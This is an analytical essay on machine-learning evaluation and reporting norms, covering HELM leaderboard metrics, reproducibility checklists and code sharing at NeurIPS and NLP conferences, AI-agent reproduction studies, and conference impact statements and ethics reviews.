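B leads when there are three models, but A takes the lead when two more are added. Neither A nor B has changed, and A still beats B on task 1 and loses to it on task 2. The new models fall between A and B on task 1 and below both on task 2, which helps A more. A developer could therefore gain or lose the top position because another developer released a model.

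Win rates also ignore how far apart models' scores are. If ten models score between 80% and 81% on a task, an improvement of one percentage point could move a model from last to first. A model that leads by 20 points gets no more credit than one that barely leads.

A model can also have a perfect win rate on a property such as fairness by being slightly fairer than every competitor, even if all the models treat some groups badly. Users who want to know whether a model is good enough for their purpose need the original scores.

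Stanford CRFM switched from win rates to mean scores for HELM Capabilities because win rates depended on which models were compared and could change with small differences in score. Mean scores solve both problems but give more influence to tasks on which models' scores vary widely. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, just ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its high score in mathematics. A lab that wanted to overtake Gemini would have good reason to work on mathematics, even if its users needed something else.

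### Did developers adopt the metrics?

No one seems to have counted how often developers cited HELM's calibration, robustness or fairness scores when they released a model. The indirect evidence is mostly discouraging. Most of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined did not cover bias at all.

Kaiyom and colleagues found that developers reported safety results on a narrow set of benchmarks that varied by company. A survey they cite counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024. Making a benchmark available is evidently not enough to make it a standard, and HELM had to fill in the missing results.

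Developers were inconsistent even in how they reported capabilities. For its long-document leaderboard, Stanford CRFM checked what companies had published. For one test, Google had used an internal version that outsiders could not run, and Meta had not specified which version of another test it used. Amazon had published no long-document results for Nova Premier. The lack of comparable numbers is therefore not good evidence that companies were specifically avoiding fairness or safety.

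HELM's scores may also have been less useful for marketing, because some models scored lower in HELM Lite than in their developers' own reports. The developers' scores were possibly higher because they had used custom prompts or more elaborate methods.

Other leaderboards were designed to give properties besides accuracy more influence. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) introduced the Dynascore, which combined accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness into a single score. Users could change the weights and see a new ranking, much as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had proposed the year before.

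Changing the weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose model X scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for fairness, and model Y scores 86 and 80. If fairness has a weight of 10% and accuracy has the rest, X wins by 87 to 85.4. If fairness has a weight of 20%, Y wins by 84.8 to 84. Adjustable weights are useful for someone choosing a model, but a developer doesn't know which weights other people will use. Most visitors probably keep the default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence over what developers have reason to improve.

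Hugging Face's second Open LLM Leaderboard, which opened in June 2024, included estimates of the carbon dioxide emitted while running each model's tests, but ranked models by their average benchmark score. The older SNLI leaderboard also listed model size without using it in the ranking. The emissions estimates could help a user find an efficient model, but a developer could not move up the default ranking by reducing emissions. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, higher-scoring models were also less likely to have documented risks.

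### Measuring guesses without hidden probabilities

Calibration has come back in another form, as a test of whether a model recognizes when it doesn't know something. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and allows them to decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

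This method needs no access to internal probabilities, and it can separate models that accuracy cannot.

Suppose two models each answer 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, the first answers 240 wrongly and declines 160, a rate of 60%. The second answers 20 wrongly and declines 380, a rate of 5%. The models are equally accurate, but most people who rely on the answers would prefer the second. A low rate can also be misleading, because a model could get a rate of zero by declining every question it was unsure about, including many it would have answered correctly.

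A low rate could mean that a developer deliberately trained a model to decline more often, but the score alone can't establish this. A training report where the developers describe that goal would be better evidence, as would a case where they chose a slightly less accurate model because it guessed less.

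## What reproducibility checklists changed

HELM's team could test a model without its developer's help, but only a lab can release its own code or report how many training runs it discarded, so conferences have to ask authors for this information. Reproducibility checklists are the best-documented of the reporting norms because organizers kept the answers and compared them with reviewers' scores and decisions.

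Pineau and colleagues call a result reproducible if someone can get it again from the same data and code. Reproducibility is a property of the study rather than the model, so a team can release everything and still care only about accuracy. But preparing code for others to use takes substantial work, so released code is better evidence of changed behavior than a completed checklist.

### Code sharing at NeurIPS in 2019

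| Papers | Share with code |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018, final versions | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019, submissions | 36% |
| ICML 2019, final versions | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019, submissions, according to authors | 38.8% |
| NeurIPS 2019, submissions, confirmed by a reviewer | 27.7% |
| NeurIPS 2019, final versions | 74.4% |

Authors said they had provided code for 38.8% of NeurIPS submissions, but at least one reviewer confirmed it for only 71.5% of those, or 27.7% of all submissions. Some reviewers probably missed a link that was there, so the true figure may lie between 27.7% and 38.8%.

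Most of the jump to 74.4% appears to have come from authors who added a code link after acceptance. The jump compares all submissions with accepted papers only, so it could in principle mean that reviewers preferred papers with code, but a chart in *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019) suggests that only about 40% of the accepted papers had code at submission. Adding links later followed the NeurIPS policy, which expected code only for accepted papers and only by the final deadline in October.

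It is hard to give the checklist much credit for this, because NeurIPS introduced its code policy in the same year, along with a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. ICML reached 67% in 2019 with a code policy but no checklist, although it also told authors that code would count in its decisions. Researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2018 had filled in a trial version of the checklist, yet fewer than half of those papers had code. The code policy seems a likelier cause, as does the general trend toward openness that Coakley and colleagues found had begun before the checklists.

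A link to code did not guarantee that others could reproduce a paper's results. The policy allowed authors to submit a new implementation instead of the original code, or code that nobody else could run because it depended on private data or special hardware.

Error bars are a better test of whether the checklist changed experiments, because researchers usually have to train a model several times to calculate them. According to Pineau and Sinha's slides, 49% of authors said they had included clearly defined error bars, 15% said they had not, and 36% said the item was not applicable. Only about 9% of papers were mainly theoretical, and only 11% of authors said the item on defining their metrics was not applicable, so at least a quarter of submissions had measured results but marked error bars as not applicable. The 49% may be too high, because Hutchinson and colleagues found error bars or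 something similar in only 13% of the papers they read from other conferences.

### How NeurIPS reviewers used the answers

Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases. They looked at it in 2,255 of these and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the cases where code was available. They wished for code in 3,881 cases where there was none.

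Pineau and colleagues found that papers with code got higher review scores, with a p-value below 0.00000001. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. With 6,743 submissions, a correlation of about 0.07 would produce such a p-value while accounting for only about half a percent of the variation in scores.

For many checklist items, papers that answered "yes" had a higher acceptance rate, and there was no item for which answering "no" was associated with a higher rate. Papers marked "not applicable" on some items about figures and tables were also accepted more often than average, possibly because theoretical papers, which have few experiments to document, were more likely to be accepted. Pineau and colleagues cautioned that a paper's topic or reviewers' expectations could explain these links.

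They were more encouraged that reviewers who found the checklist useful gave higher scores. I would not read much into this, because a reviewer who already likes a paper may also be kinder about its checklist.

Company researchers were less likely than academics to provide code at submission, yet NeurIPS accepted their papers at a higher rate. Their papers may have had other strengths, such as larger experiments. Some company researchers objected to the policy because their software was proprietary, but most had released code by the final deadline.

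### Did reporting improve in NLP?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Reproducibility in NLP*, in which Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge analyzed 10,405 checklists from EMNLP 2020 and three NLP conferences in 2021. They excluded submissions that were withdrawn or rejected without review.

The baseline was 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Eight of the ten items that could be compared were more common in accepted papers after the checklist was introduced. For example, papers more often reported details of efficiency, summary statistics and hyperparameters (the settings researchers choose before training a model).

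The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because a person checking a paper has to find the information, while an author only has to say it is there. Suppose 30% of papers report their running time both before and after the checklist. A careful reader would find the running time in 30% of the earlier papers. In the later group, authors answer "yes" for the 30% that report it, but also for a fifth of the other papers, perhaps because they consider a vague sentence good enough. The self-reported rate is then 44%, an apparent rise of 14 percentage points even though reporting has not changed.

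The 2018 sample also introduces a bias in the other direction. It contained only papers with experiments, which have more to report, so the baseline may be too high. The baseline is also imprecise, because a rate near 50% in a sample of 50 papers has a margin of error of about 14 points. Large increases on several items would be hard to dismiss entirely, but a small increase on any one item is weak evidence of change.

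Changes in wording could matter just as much. For one item, EMNLP first asked for the average and spread of results as a function of the number of settings tried, then a year later accepted any summary statistics. The share of "yes" answers differed by 27.3 percentage points between the two meetings, but because the question had changed, that difference alone doesn't show that statistical practice did.

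Apart from such cases, the answers hardly changed. The largest difference between conferences on any item was 6.6 points, and Magnusson and colleagues concluded that reporting had stagnated after an initial improvement. One year is a short time to judge a trend, but they also found no sign that more authors were sharing code.

### Why more "yes" answers went with acceptance

Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by the number of "yes" answers and calculated each group's acceptance rate. Groups with more "yes" answers tended to have higher rates, and a straight line explained 53% of the variation between groups (r² = 0.53). Lines fitted to individual conferences explained 22% to 46%.

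This does not mean that the checklist explained half of the conferences' decisions. Averaging hides nearly all the differences between individual papers. Imagine three equally large groups:

| "Yes" answers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 35% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 15 | 45% |

The three rates lie exactly on a line, so r² is 1. But the number of "yes" answers would explain less than 1% of the variation in whether individual papers were accepted, because most papers in every group were rejected.

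In the real data, submissions with a "yes" on a typical item had an acceptance rate 0.9 points above average, and those with a "no" had a rate 0.7 points below. Reporting may not have caused even this small gap. A careful team may both write a better paper and record its settings, in which case making a careless team record its settings would not improve its paper.

Submissions that answered "yes" on running time did 4.3 points better than average, the best result of any checklist item. Authors could answer "yes" even for a very slow model if they reported its running time, so the association is not evidence that reviewers rewarded efficiency.

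The 664 submissions with "yes" for every item, 6.4% of the total, broke the pattern. Their acceptance rate was on average about 7 points lower than that of other submissions to the same conference. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked everything to get through the form. At NAACL 2021, the one conference that let authors leave items blank, the acceptance rate was 24.1 points below average for entirely blank forms and 3.3 points below for all-yes forms. Careless authors there may have left the form empty instead of ticking every box.

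The dip reflects well on the reviewers, who evidently didn't treat a perfect form as proof of a good paper. But it also means that some researchers ticked boxes only for show.

### Code and new data earned little credit

Magnusson and colleagues also had reviewers' ratings, from two of the conferences, of how reproducible each paper seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. Papers with a link to code scored 0.30 higher than papers without one, the largest difference for any checklist item. Yet the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate. Authors claimed code for 45.9% of all submissions and 47.5% of accepted ones.

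Reviewers clearly noticed the code and thought it helped, so not reading the checklist can't explain the result. They may have given reproducibility little weight compared with novelty and accuracy. Or papers without code may have had other strengths that made up for it, as company papers at NeurIPS perhaps did. Either way, these figures would give an author little reason to finish the code before the deadline, which fits the divided-effort model.

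The results for data are more discouraging. About 44.5% of submissions collected new data, and their acceptance rate was 5.1 points lower than that of other submissions. Poor documentation doesn't seem to be the reason, since the 86% of these submissions that described how the data was collected also did worse than average. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the field values modeling above data collection, though datasets may also be harder to reproduce. If they are right about the field's preferences, datasheets add work to research that is already less likely to be accepted.

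Reviewers were not very strict about missing information, either. Among submissions that had new data and gave clear answers, nearly one in eleven neither described how the data was collected nor provided it. The conferences still accepted 28.9% of these, compared with 39.4% of submissions overall.

NLP reviewers seemed to like the checklist more than NeurIPS reviewers did. Among NLP reviewers, 17.0% called it very useful and 59.9% somewhat useful. But NeurIPS reviewers had no "somewhat" option, so many who were lukewarm may have answered "no".

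### Code sharing since 2019

If the checklists had established a lasting habit, code sharing should have stayed high or continued to rise. Whether it did depends heavily on how researchers count it. *Paper2Code* (2025) looked for GitHub links in the abstracts of papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS 2024 and found them in 19.5%. That figure certainly understates code sharing, because many authors put the link elsewhere.

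In *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026) examined papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at those three conferences and two computer vision conferences. The share with public code rose for several years, then fell markedly at all five in 2025. The decline had begun in 2023 at ICLR and CVPR. A shift toward theory can't explain the decline, because the share of papers on topics that call for experiments was growing. Hicsonmez and colleagues write that, in their experience, researchers who don't release their code tend to blame a lack of time, a developer's departure or company secrecy.

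Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, give a more favorable picture of NeurIPS 2025. They sampled 1,000 papers and used an AI system to search the text, supplements and links. Of the 687 papers it could fully verify, 33% came with code, data and trained models, and another 44% had code but no trained model. In total, 77% had code, which is close to the 2019 figure. But the other 313 papers could have a very different rate. If none of them had code, the overall share would be about 53%, and if all of them did, it would be about 84%. The count is therefore too uncertain to show whether code sharing has risen or fallen since 2019.

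Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (April 2020) announced a second checklist, covering the contents of code repositories, as part of the NeurIPS submission process. NeurIPS guidelines also request a license file, which tells other people how they may use the code. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) compared repositories from three 2024 conferences and found that those from NeurIPS were the least likely to include a license. Adding one takes a few minutes, so the guidelines evidently had limited influence on authors.

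### Stricter rules about the form

Organizers have since become stricter, mostly about completing the form. According to the current NeurIPS template, reprinted in *Lost in the Request* (2026), a paper without the checklist will be rejected before review. Authors must briefly justify every answer. Reviewers can see the answers and should treat them as one factor in their evaluation. NeurIPS publishes the answers with accepted papers, and in 2024 it also tested an AI assistant for checking them.

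The rules on the research itself remain lenient. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material that contains it. Under the checklist's instructions, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code unless the code is central to the contribution.

Some honest answers are also hard to interpret. In *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the researchers answered "no" on open access to data and code, although they had released their code, test questions and result tables. They chose the cautious answer because they had withheld the raw text of the models' responses. Counting "yes" answers to estimate code sharing would miss this paper.

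At ACL Rolling Review, a misleading checklist answer can lead to rejection without review, and since EMNLP 2025 readers have been able to compare the published answers with the paper. Both give authors more reason to answer truthfully but little reason to run more experiments, because a justified "no" is still acceptable. ACL Rolling Review advises authors to read the checklist early, saying it will probably influence how they do the research. That seems plausible for students writing their first paper, but many other authors presumably first see the questions when they fill in the submission form.

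AAAI, a large general AI conference, goes further in its 2027 instructions. Reviewers must judge reproducibility from the submitted materials, ignoring promises to release code after acceptance, and their judgment contributes to the decision. This rule would have affected the many NeurIPS 2019 authors who linked to their code only after acceptance.

AAAI gives authors three days after the paper deadline to submit code. Magnusson and colleagues had recommended a week. At ICML, supplementary material is due with the paper, and submissions can't link to public repositories because that could reveal who wrote the paper.

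IJCAI, another general AI conference, provides a checklist as a guide but doesn't collect it from authors. Reviewers grade each paper's reproducibility directly. The AAAI and IJCAI rules come closer to rewarding reproducibility than a compulsory form does. Whether they work will depend on how much weight reviewers give reproducibility, and the 2021 NLP data suggest that reviewers may give it very little.

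Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit records of their training runs, the model's outputs and the code that calculates the scores, so that reviewers can recalculate some of the paper's results. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short script took about 5 minutes on average and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour. These checks would catch calculation errors, but an author could still forge the outputs.

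### Reproducibility as a research topic

Reproducing someone else's paper has also become more respectable. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began at ICLR in 2018, and much of the early work came from university courses. For the 2019 NeurIPS edition, volunteers signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted.

Replication studies rarely propose a new method or beat the best existing score, so the field's emphasis on novelty works against them. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) gives this as the reason the reproducibility challenge's organizers kept improving the rewards for such studies. They moved publication from a specialist journal to the more prestigious *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2023 and held a separate conference in 2025. For 2026, the challenge became an official NeurIPS track.

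Reproducibility studies have a slightly lower status at NeurIPS than ordinary papers. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, TMLR must first accept a study, which researchers then present at the conference in Sydney alongside papers from the other tracks. The study does not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Failed replications are as welcome as successful ones.

In the reproducibility challenge, researchers pursue reproducibility as a research goal, the highest of the five levels. The checklist did not start this, since the challenge predates it, although Joelle Pineau led both. Like fairness research, reproducibility research may remain a separate specialty, but it could more easily influence other researchers by making it more likely that someone will expose their unreliable results.

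### Are results easier to reproduce?

Better descriptions would matter most if they helped other people get the same results. Three studies offer some evidence, but their methods differ greatly.

| Study | Papers | Who tried | Success with code | Success without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raff (2019) | 255 | One researcher, over several years | Not tested | 63.5% |
| Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* | 22, from 2012 to 2016 | A small team, up to 40 hours per paper | 86%, at least partly | 33%, at least partly |
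| Salunkhe and colleagues | 100, from NeurIPS 2025 | AI agents | 41% with trained models, 27% without | 15% |

The table doesn't show that papers are getting worse, because the reproduction attempts it compares differed. Edward Raff, whose work Pineau and colleagues cite as a baseline, wrote his own code for each paper and chose papers in areas he knew well, while AI agents had to work on unfamiliar subjects.

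Gundersen and colleagues began with 30 highly cited AI studies and dropped eight for which they lacked the data or hardware. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers that shared code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data. In a sample this small, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time even if sharing code made no difference. The original studies predate the checklists, so the result is evidence about the value of sharing code, not about the effect of the checklists.

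The team finished every experiment for only three papers, none of which had shared code. Even the full successes among papers with code therefore covered only some of the original experiments. In a separate 2022 study that Gundersen and colleagues cite, researchers reran eight NLP papers with open code and data and succeeded for only 25% of them.

Gundersen and colleagues also compared the problems they encountered with the items on conference checklists. Attempts to reproduce a paper tended to fail when its information about the data was unclear, such as which version the authors had used or how they had split it for training and testing. Missing hyperparameters and poorly documented code were not associated with failure, as long as the authors had shared some readable code. With 22 papers, these patterns are only suggestive, but they raise the possibility that authors spend time on checklist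 items that do little for reproducibility.

Salunkhe and colleagues provide the only evidence in the table from papers written after the checklists. For each paper, they chose the experiment that needed the least computing among those that supported its main claim, gave an AI agent everything its authors had released, and set a limit on computing time. Another AI system checked whether the agent had really obtained the published number. The table shows the best result among four agents for each type of paper.

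Most of the failures probably reflect the agents' limits more than problems with the papers. On average, failed attempts used only 29% of the available computing time, and the most common mistake was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Three of the four agents used models that anyone can download, and a stronger model might have succeeded more often. The 41% is therefore better understood as a minimum for papers with everything released.

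To set the limits, Salunkhe and colleagues needed to know how much computing each experiment required, but they could take this directly from only 20 of the 100 papers. Pineau and Sinha reported that 88% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 said they described their computing infrastructure. Both figures can be accurate, because an author can name the type of processor without saying how long it ran, which matters at least as much to someone planning to repeat the work.

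To find out whether reproducibility improved, researchers would need to test papers from before and after the checklists using the same method. AI agents make this affordable for the first time. A study would need nearly 400 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of successful reproductions from 40% to 50%. It would also have to account for old software that no longer installs, which would make the earlier papers look less reproducible, and for agents trained on the earlier papers' code, which would make those papers look more reproducible.

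Hugging Face's larger effort, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, invites coding agents to test the major claims of every paper at that conference. If this becomes routine, authors may come to expect their experiments to be rerun, which could improve reproducibility more than another checklist item would. For now, the organizers have had to recheck every report that a paper was wrong, and an author whose result doesn't replicate can reasonably blame the agent.

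## Impact, ethics and fairness requirements at conferences

It is much harder to check whether authors thought seriously about who their work might hurt than to test a reproducibility claim, which anyone with enough computing power can do by rerunning the code. Conferences have mostly relied on what authors write about possible harms and, since 2020, on ethics reviewers who read a small share of the papers.

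### Discussing harm is different from measuring fairness

A conference can make three quite different demands in the name of ethics. For an imaginary paper on face recognition, authors might respond like this:

| Demand | What the authors might write |
|---|---|
| Discuss possible harm | Police could use this method for mass surveillance. |
| Answer a question about bias | Our photographs may include too few older people. |
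| Report fairness results | The error rate was 3% for younger adults and 8% for older ones. |

Reporting error rates by age also takes more work than speculating about surveillance, which an author can do on the day of the deadline. For the error rates, authors need to know the ages of the people in the photographs and run another analysis, which may reveal a problem they hadn't suspected.

In 2020, NeurIPS required an impact statement that only had to discuss possible effects. A checklist replaced the statement in 2021 and included a question about whether authors had discussed potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS also asked authors, in that year's ethics guidelines, to comment on whether their data might contain or worsen bias against people based on characteristics such as gender or race.

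*Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) introduced a code that goes a little further. In it, NeurIPS tells contributors to inspect models and datasets for bias against people with protected characteristics. An author could hardly do that for a face recognition model without comparing its results across groups, but the clause does not require anyone to publish the comparison.

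Other conferences have also focused on discussion. ICML introduced an impact statement in 2024 and supplies a sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting. Counting the papers that contain this sentence could give a rough measure of boilerplate there. EMNLP made a limitations section compulsory in 2022, and ACL did the same in 2023. Authors can use that section to admit that they tested only English or only one kind of speaker, but many limitations have nothing to do with social harm. According to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), CVPR and ICLR had also set ethical expectations for authors by 2021.

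None of these conferences has made fairness results a general requirement for papers. A conference could require them only for papers that test a model on data about people, and researchers could mark the item "not applicable" for other papers, as they already do with many checklist items. A rule covering every paper would make little sense, since a proof about optimization has no error rate for women or men.

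### What authors wrote in 2020

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the impact statements from all 1,898 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2020. The statements averaged 169 words, with a median of 138, so most were about a short paragraph long. NeurIPS had given authors a 191-word example, which may have influenced how much they thought they needed to write.

About 10% of authors effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable." Ashurst and colleagues read every statement of 60 words or fewer to find these cases, and judged 74 of them ambiguous. The share that opted out was between 7% and 11%, depending on how the ambiguous cases are counted.

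| Main subject of the paper | Average words | Opted out |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 117 | 25% |
| Optimization | 118 | 24% |
| Applications | 203 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 211 | 1% |

These differences are appropriate, because a theorem has less obvious potential to harm people than a medical classifier. Three quarters of theory papers included a statement even though NeurIPS had allowed very theoretical papers to omit it. Among applied papers, however, statements in computer vision averaged only 166 words, compared with 265 in health, even though some vision methods are useful for surveillance.

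The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It included OpenAI's own tests for gender, racial and religious bias, so authors could choose to report fairness results in a broader impact section. This paper raised the average length of NLP statements from 223 words to 340.

The length of an impact statement is a poor measure of its candor, since authors can fill a paragraph with benefits. Ashurst and colleagues found that the average statement had 4.6 words meaning "positive" and 3.6 meaning "negative," and about twice as many words for strengths as for limitations. This suggests that the statements emphasized benefits, but word counts are a crude measure, because a sentence saying that a method avoids negative effects adds to the negative count even though it praises the method.

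Word counts also can't show how many authors named a specific harm or the people who would suffer it. Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely. According to Ashurst and colleagues' summary of the results, authors discussed effects on privacy, labor and the environment, among others, and varied in how specific and certain they were.

The authors may have missed some harms because of where they worked. Two thirds of the papers had an author at a North American institution, and only three had one at an African institution.

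### What happened when the statement became optional

The change in 2021 was a natural test of whether authors had come to see the statement as a normal part of a paper. If they had, most should have kept writing one. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the papers accepted that year and found a discussion of social impact in 768 of them, or 32.9%. The median length in the main text was 113 words. The year before, about 90% of papers had contained a real attempt at such a discussion.

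Liu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "societal impact," so they could have missed discussions that used other words. They read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no missed discussions. A sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 22%. Even at that rate, fewer than half of all papers would have discussed their impact.

NeurIPS had also changed its guidance from covering both good and bad outcomes in 2020 to concentrating on bad ones in 2021, so some authors may have dropped the section because they had only benefits to report. Still, most of the discussion in 2020 seems to have depended on the requirement, and one year was not enough to make discussing impacts a habit.

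The authors who continued were presumably more willing than average to discuss harm. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of 231 of their statements and coded what they said:

| Content of the statement | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive effects | 84 | 36% |
| Harm from using the method in the wrong setting | 41 | 18% |
| Harm from malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| A proposed way to reduce harm | 26 | 11% |
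| No social impact because the work is theoretical | 18 | 8% |
| A step the authors had already taken to reduce harm | 5 | 2% |

Many authors treated the problem as lying outside their own work. Some told practitioners to take care without explaining how. Others argued that their method had the same problems as the rest of its subfield and added no new ones. One paper, for example, mentioned fairness and privacy problems with clustering methods in general. That argument may be correct for any one paper, but if every author in a subfield makes it, nobody takes responsibility for the shared problems.

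The last row of the table is the most relevant to what researchers optimize, because these authors had done something besides writing. Five statements out of 231 would correspond to roughly 17 of the 2,334 papers accepted that year. The form may not have caused even these changes. In one example, the authors worried about the environmental impact of training large models and said they had reduced it with a faster algorithm. A faster algorithm is a respectable technical contribution on its own, so they would probably have developed it anyway.

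### How often ethics reviewers blocked a paper

A statement has more force if someone can reject the paper over it. In 2020, NeurIPS recruited 22 ethics reviewers to assess papers that had strong technical reviews but had also raised ethical concerns. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) quotes the program chairs' account of what happened. Thirteen papers met both conditions. The chairs rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact statement or removing a problematic dataset. (Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, but the 2020 call allowed it.)

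These four rejections affected authors whose papers would otherwise probably have been accepted. But the blog's author pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria the organizers had used. Other researchers could therefore learn little from the rejections about what to avoid.

Later conferences sent more papers to ethics reviewers without rejecting many more.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers that ethics reviewers assessed | Rejections on ethical grounds |
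|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | – | 13 | 4 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 allocated | 4 recommended |
| NeurIPS 2021, main track | 265 | 250 | 1 |
| ACL 2024 | 391 | 75 identified | 4 recommended |

About 1 in 9,000 submissions to the main track of NeurIPS 2021 was rejected on ethical grounds. The chairs accepted eight other papers conditionally, and all eight met the conditions. In the divided-effort model, a penalty this rare adds almost nothing to the reward for working on fairness. It could matter much more to someone building a face generator or scraping personal data, who could reasonably expect a reviewer to object.

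The NLP figures look similar. NAACL (2021), the North American counterpart of ACL, made an ethics section optional but asked every reviewer to consider ethical problems. Its ethics chairs considered 30 papers that were still in contention for acceptance. They recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 with conditions and rejecting four. Track chairs made the final decisions.

At ACL, authors receive their reviews from ACL Rolling Review before deciding whether to submit the paper to the conference, so ethics reviews can also affect which papers are submitted. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), authors submitted 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethical issues but only 7 of the 26 with serious ones. Some may have decided not to submit because of the ethics review. Papers with serious ethical issues may also have had worse technical reviews, in which case many authors would not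 have submitted them anyway.

### Whether a flag means anything

An author has a reason to deal with an ethical problem in advance only if reviewers are likely to notice it. NeurIPS could check this in 2021 because it gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. At least one committee flagged 42 of them, but both flagged only three. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so reviewers were responding to something in the papers. But if one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too was only about 13%.

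Ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other on 26% of the papers that had two ethics reviews, while both found no problem with about 35%. Some ordinary reviewers had used the ethics flag for plagiarism or for papers they didn't like. Others had failed to flag papers on face generation and papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn. The organizers found these papers late in the process by searching for keywords.

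NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Some reviewers flagged papers because the results were badly presented, so the lower rate should not be read as a penalty for ethical problems.

Trends in flagging are no easier to interpret. At NeurIPS, the share of submissions that reviewers flagged fell from 4.37% in 2022 to 3.77% in 2023, which NeurIPS (2023) took as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. By the same reasoning, the rise to 5.48%, or 958 papers, in 2024 would suggest that they were taking it less seriously (NeurIPS, 2024). The rate seems more likely to depend on reviewers' instructions, their attention and the mix of papers. The counts are also uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives 419 flagged papers in the main track, while the following year's organizers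 give 362 for the same conference.

Flags for bias and fairness in the main track rose from 47 in 2022 to 122 in 2023, and flags for poor evaluation and legal problems also more than doubled. A change in the review form, rather than growing concern, probably explains much of the increase in all three. In 2022 reviewers could leave the type of problem blank or choose "I don't know," but in 2023 they had to name at least one type.

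### What ethics reviewers asked authors to change

Liu and colleagues also read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from NeurIPS 2021. The ethics reviewer recommended adding something to the paper in 64 of the reviews and removing something in only six. About half asked authors to identify or discuss a problem more fully, while 27% asked for steps toward reducing it, so most of the extra work was writing.

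In one small but clear case, a conference's ethics review changed an experiment. A team had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and explained that they chose it because an earlier paper had used it. After the review, they agreed to replace it. The case also shows how a bad choice can spread when authors copy one another's test data to make their scores comparable.

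Another ethics reviewer said that a paper on human faces should document how well its method worked for different subjects, as well as for the whole dataset. No conference rule demanded such disaggregated results, and the reviewer asked for them because somebody happened to flag the paper. If reviewers had asked the same of every paper about faces, authors would have had a reason to collect the necessary information in advance.

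Authors promised to adopt at least some of the suggestions whenever they replied and the suggestions applied. However, the sample includes every accepted paper that went through ethics review but leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews were private, and authors close to acceptance have good reason to be agreeable. Bengio and colleagues found that authors replied to only 31% of all the 2021 ethics reviews.

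### Rules that ask for results by group

Medicine has gone further than the general machine learning conferences, with a guideline that covers actual results as well as possible harms. Under TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 for papers on models that predict a patient's diagnosis or future health, authors should report performance for important subgroups of patients and explain any steps they took to address fairness.

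A request for subgroup results is hard to satisfy at the last minute. Suppose a model is right for 80% of 500 patients, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. If only 25 of those patients belong to a minority group, and the model is also right for 80% of them, the margin for that group is about 16 points. Researchers can report that figure, but they could miss a large gap in accuracy between the group and other patients. To learn whether the model works for the group, they would have had to recruit more of its members at the start of the study. A requirement for useful subgroup results could therefore change how researchers design a study, which a paragraph about harm rarely does.

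It is less clear whether the guideline has had this effect. Around nine in ten surgical AI papers at MICCAI ignored fairness or bias both in 2023, before the guideline was published, and in 2025, after it. That is discouraging, but many surgical papers are about finding instruments or tissue in images, and their authors may not have thought that a guideline on predicting patients' health applied to them. A better test would compare clinical prediction papers in journals that enforce the guideline with similar papers in journals that only recommend it.

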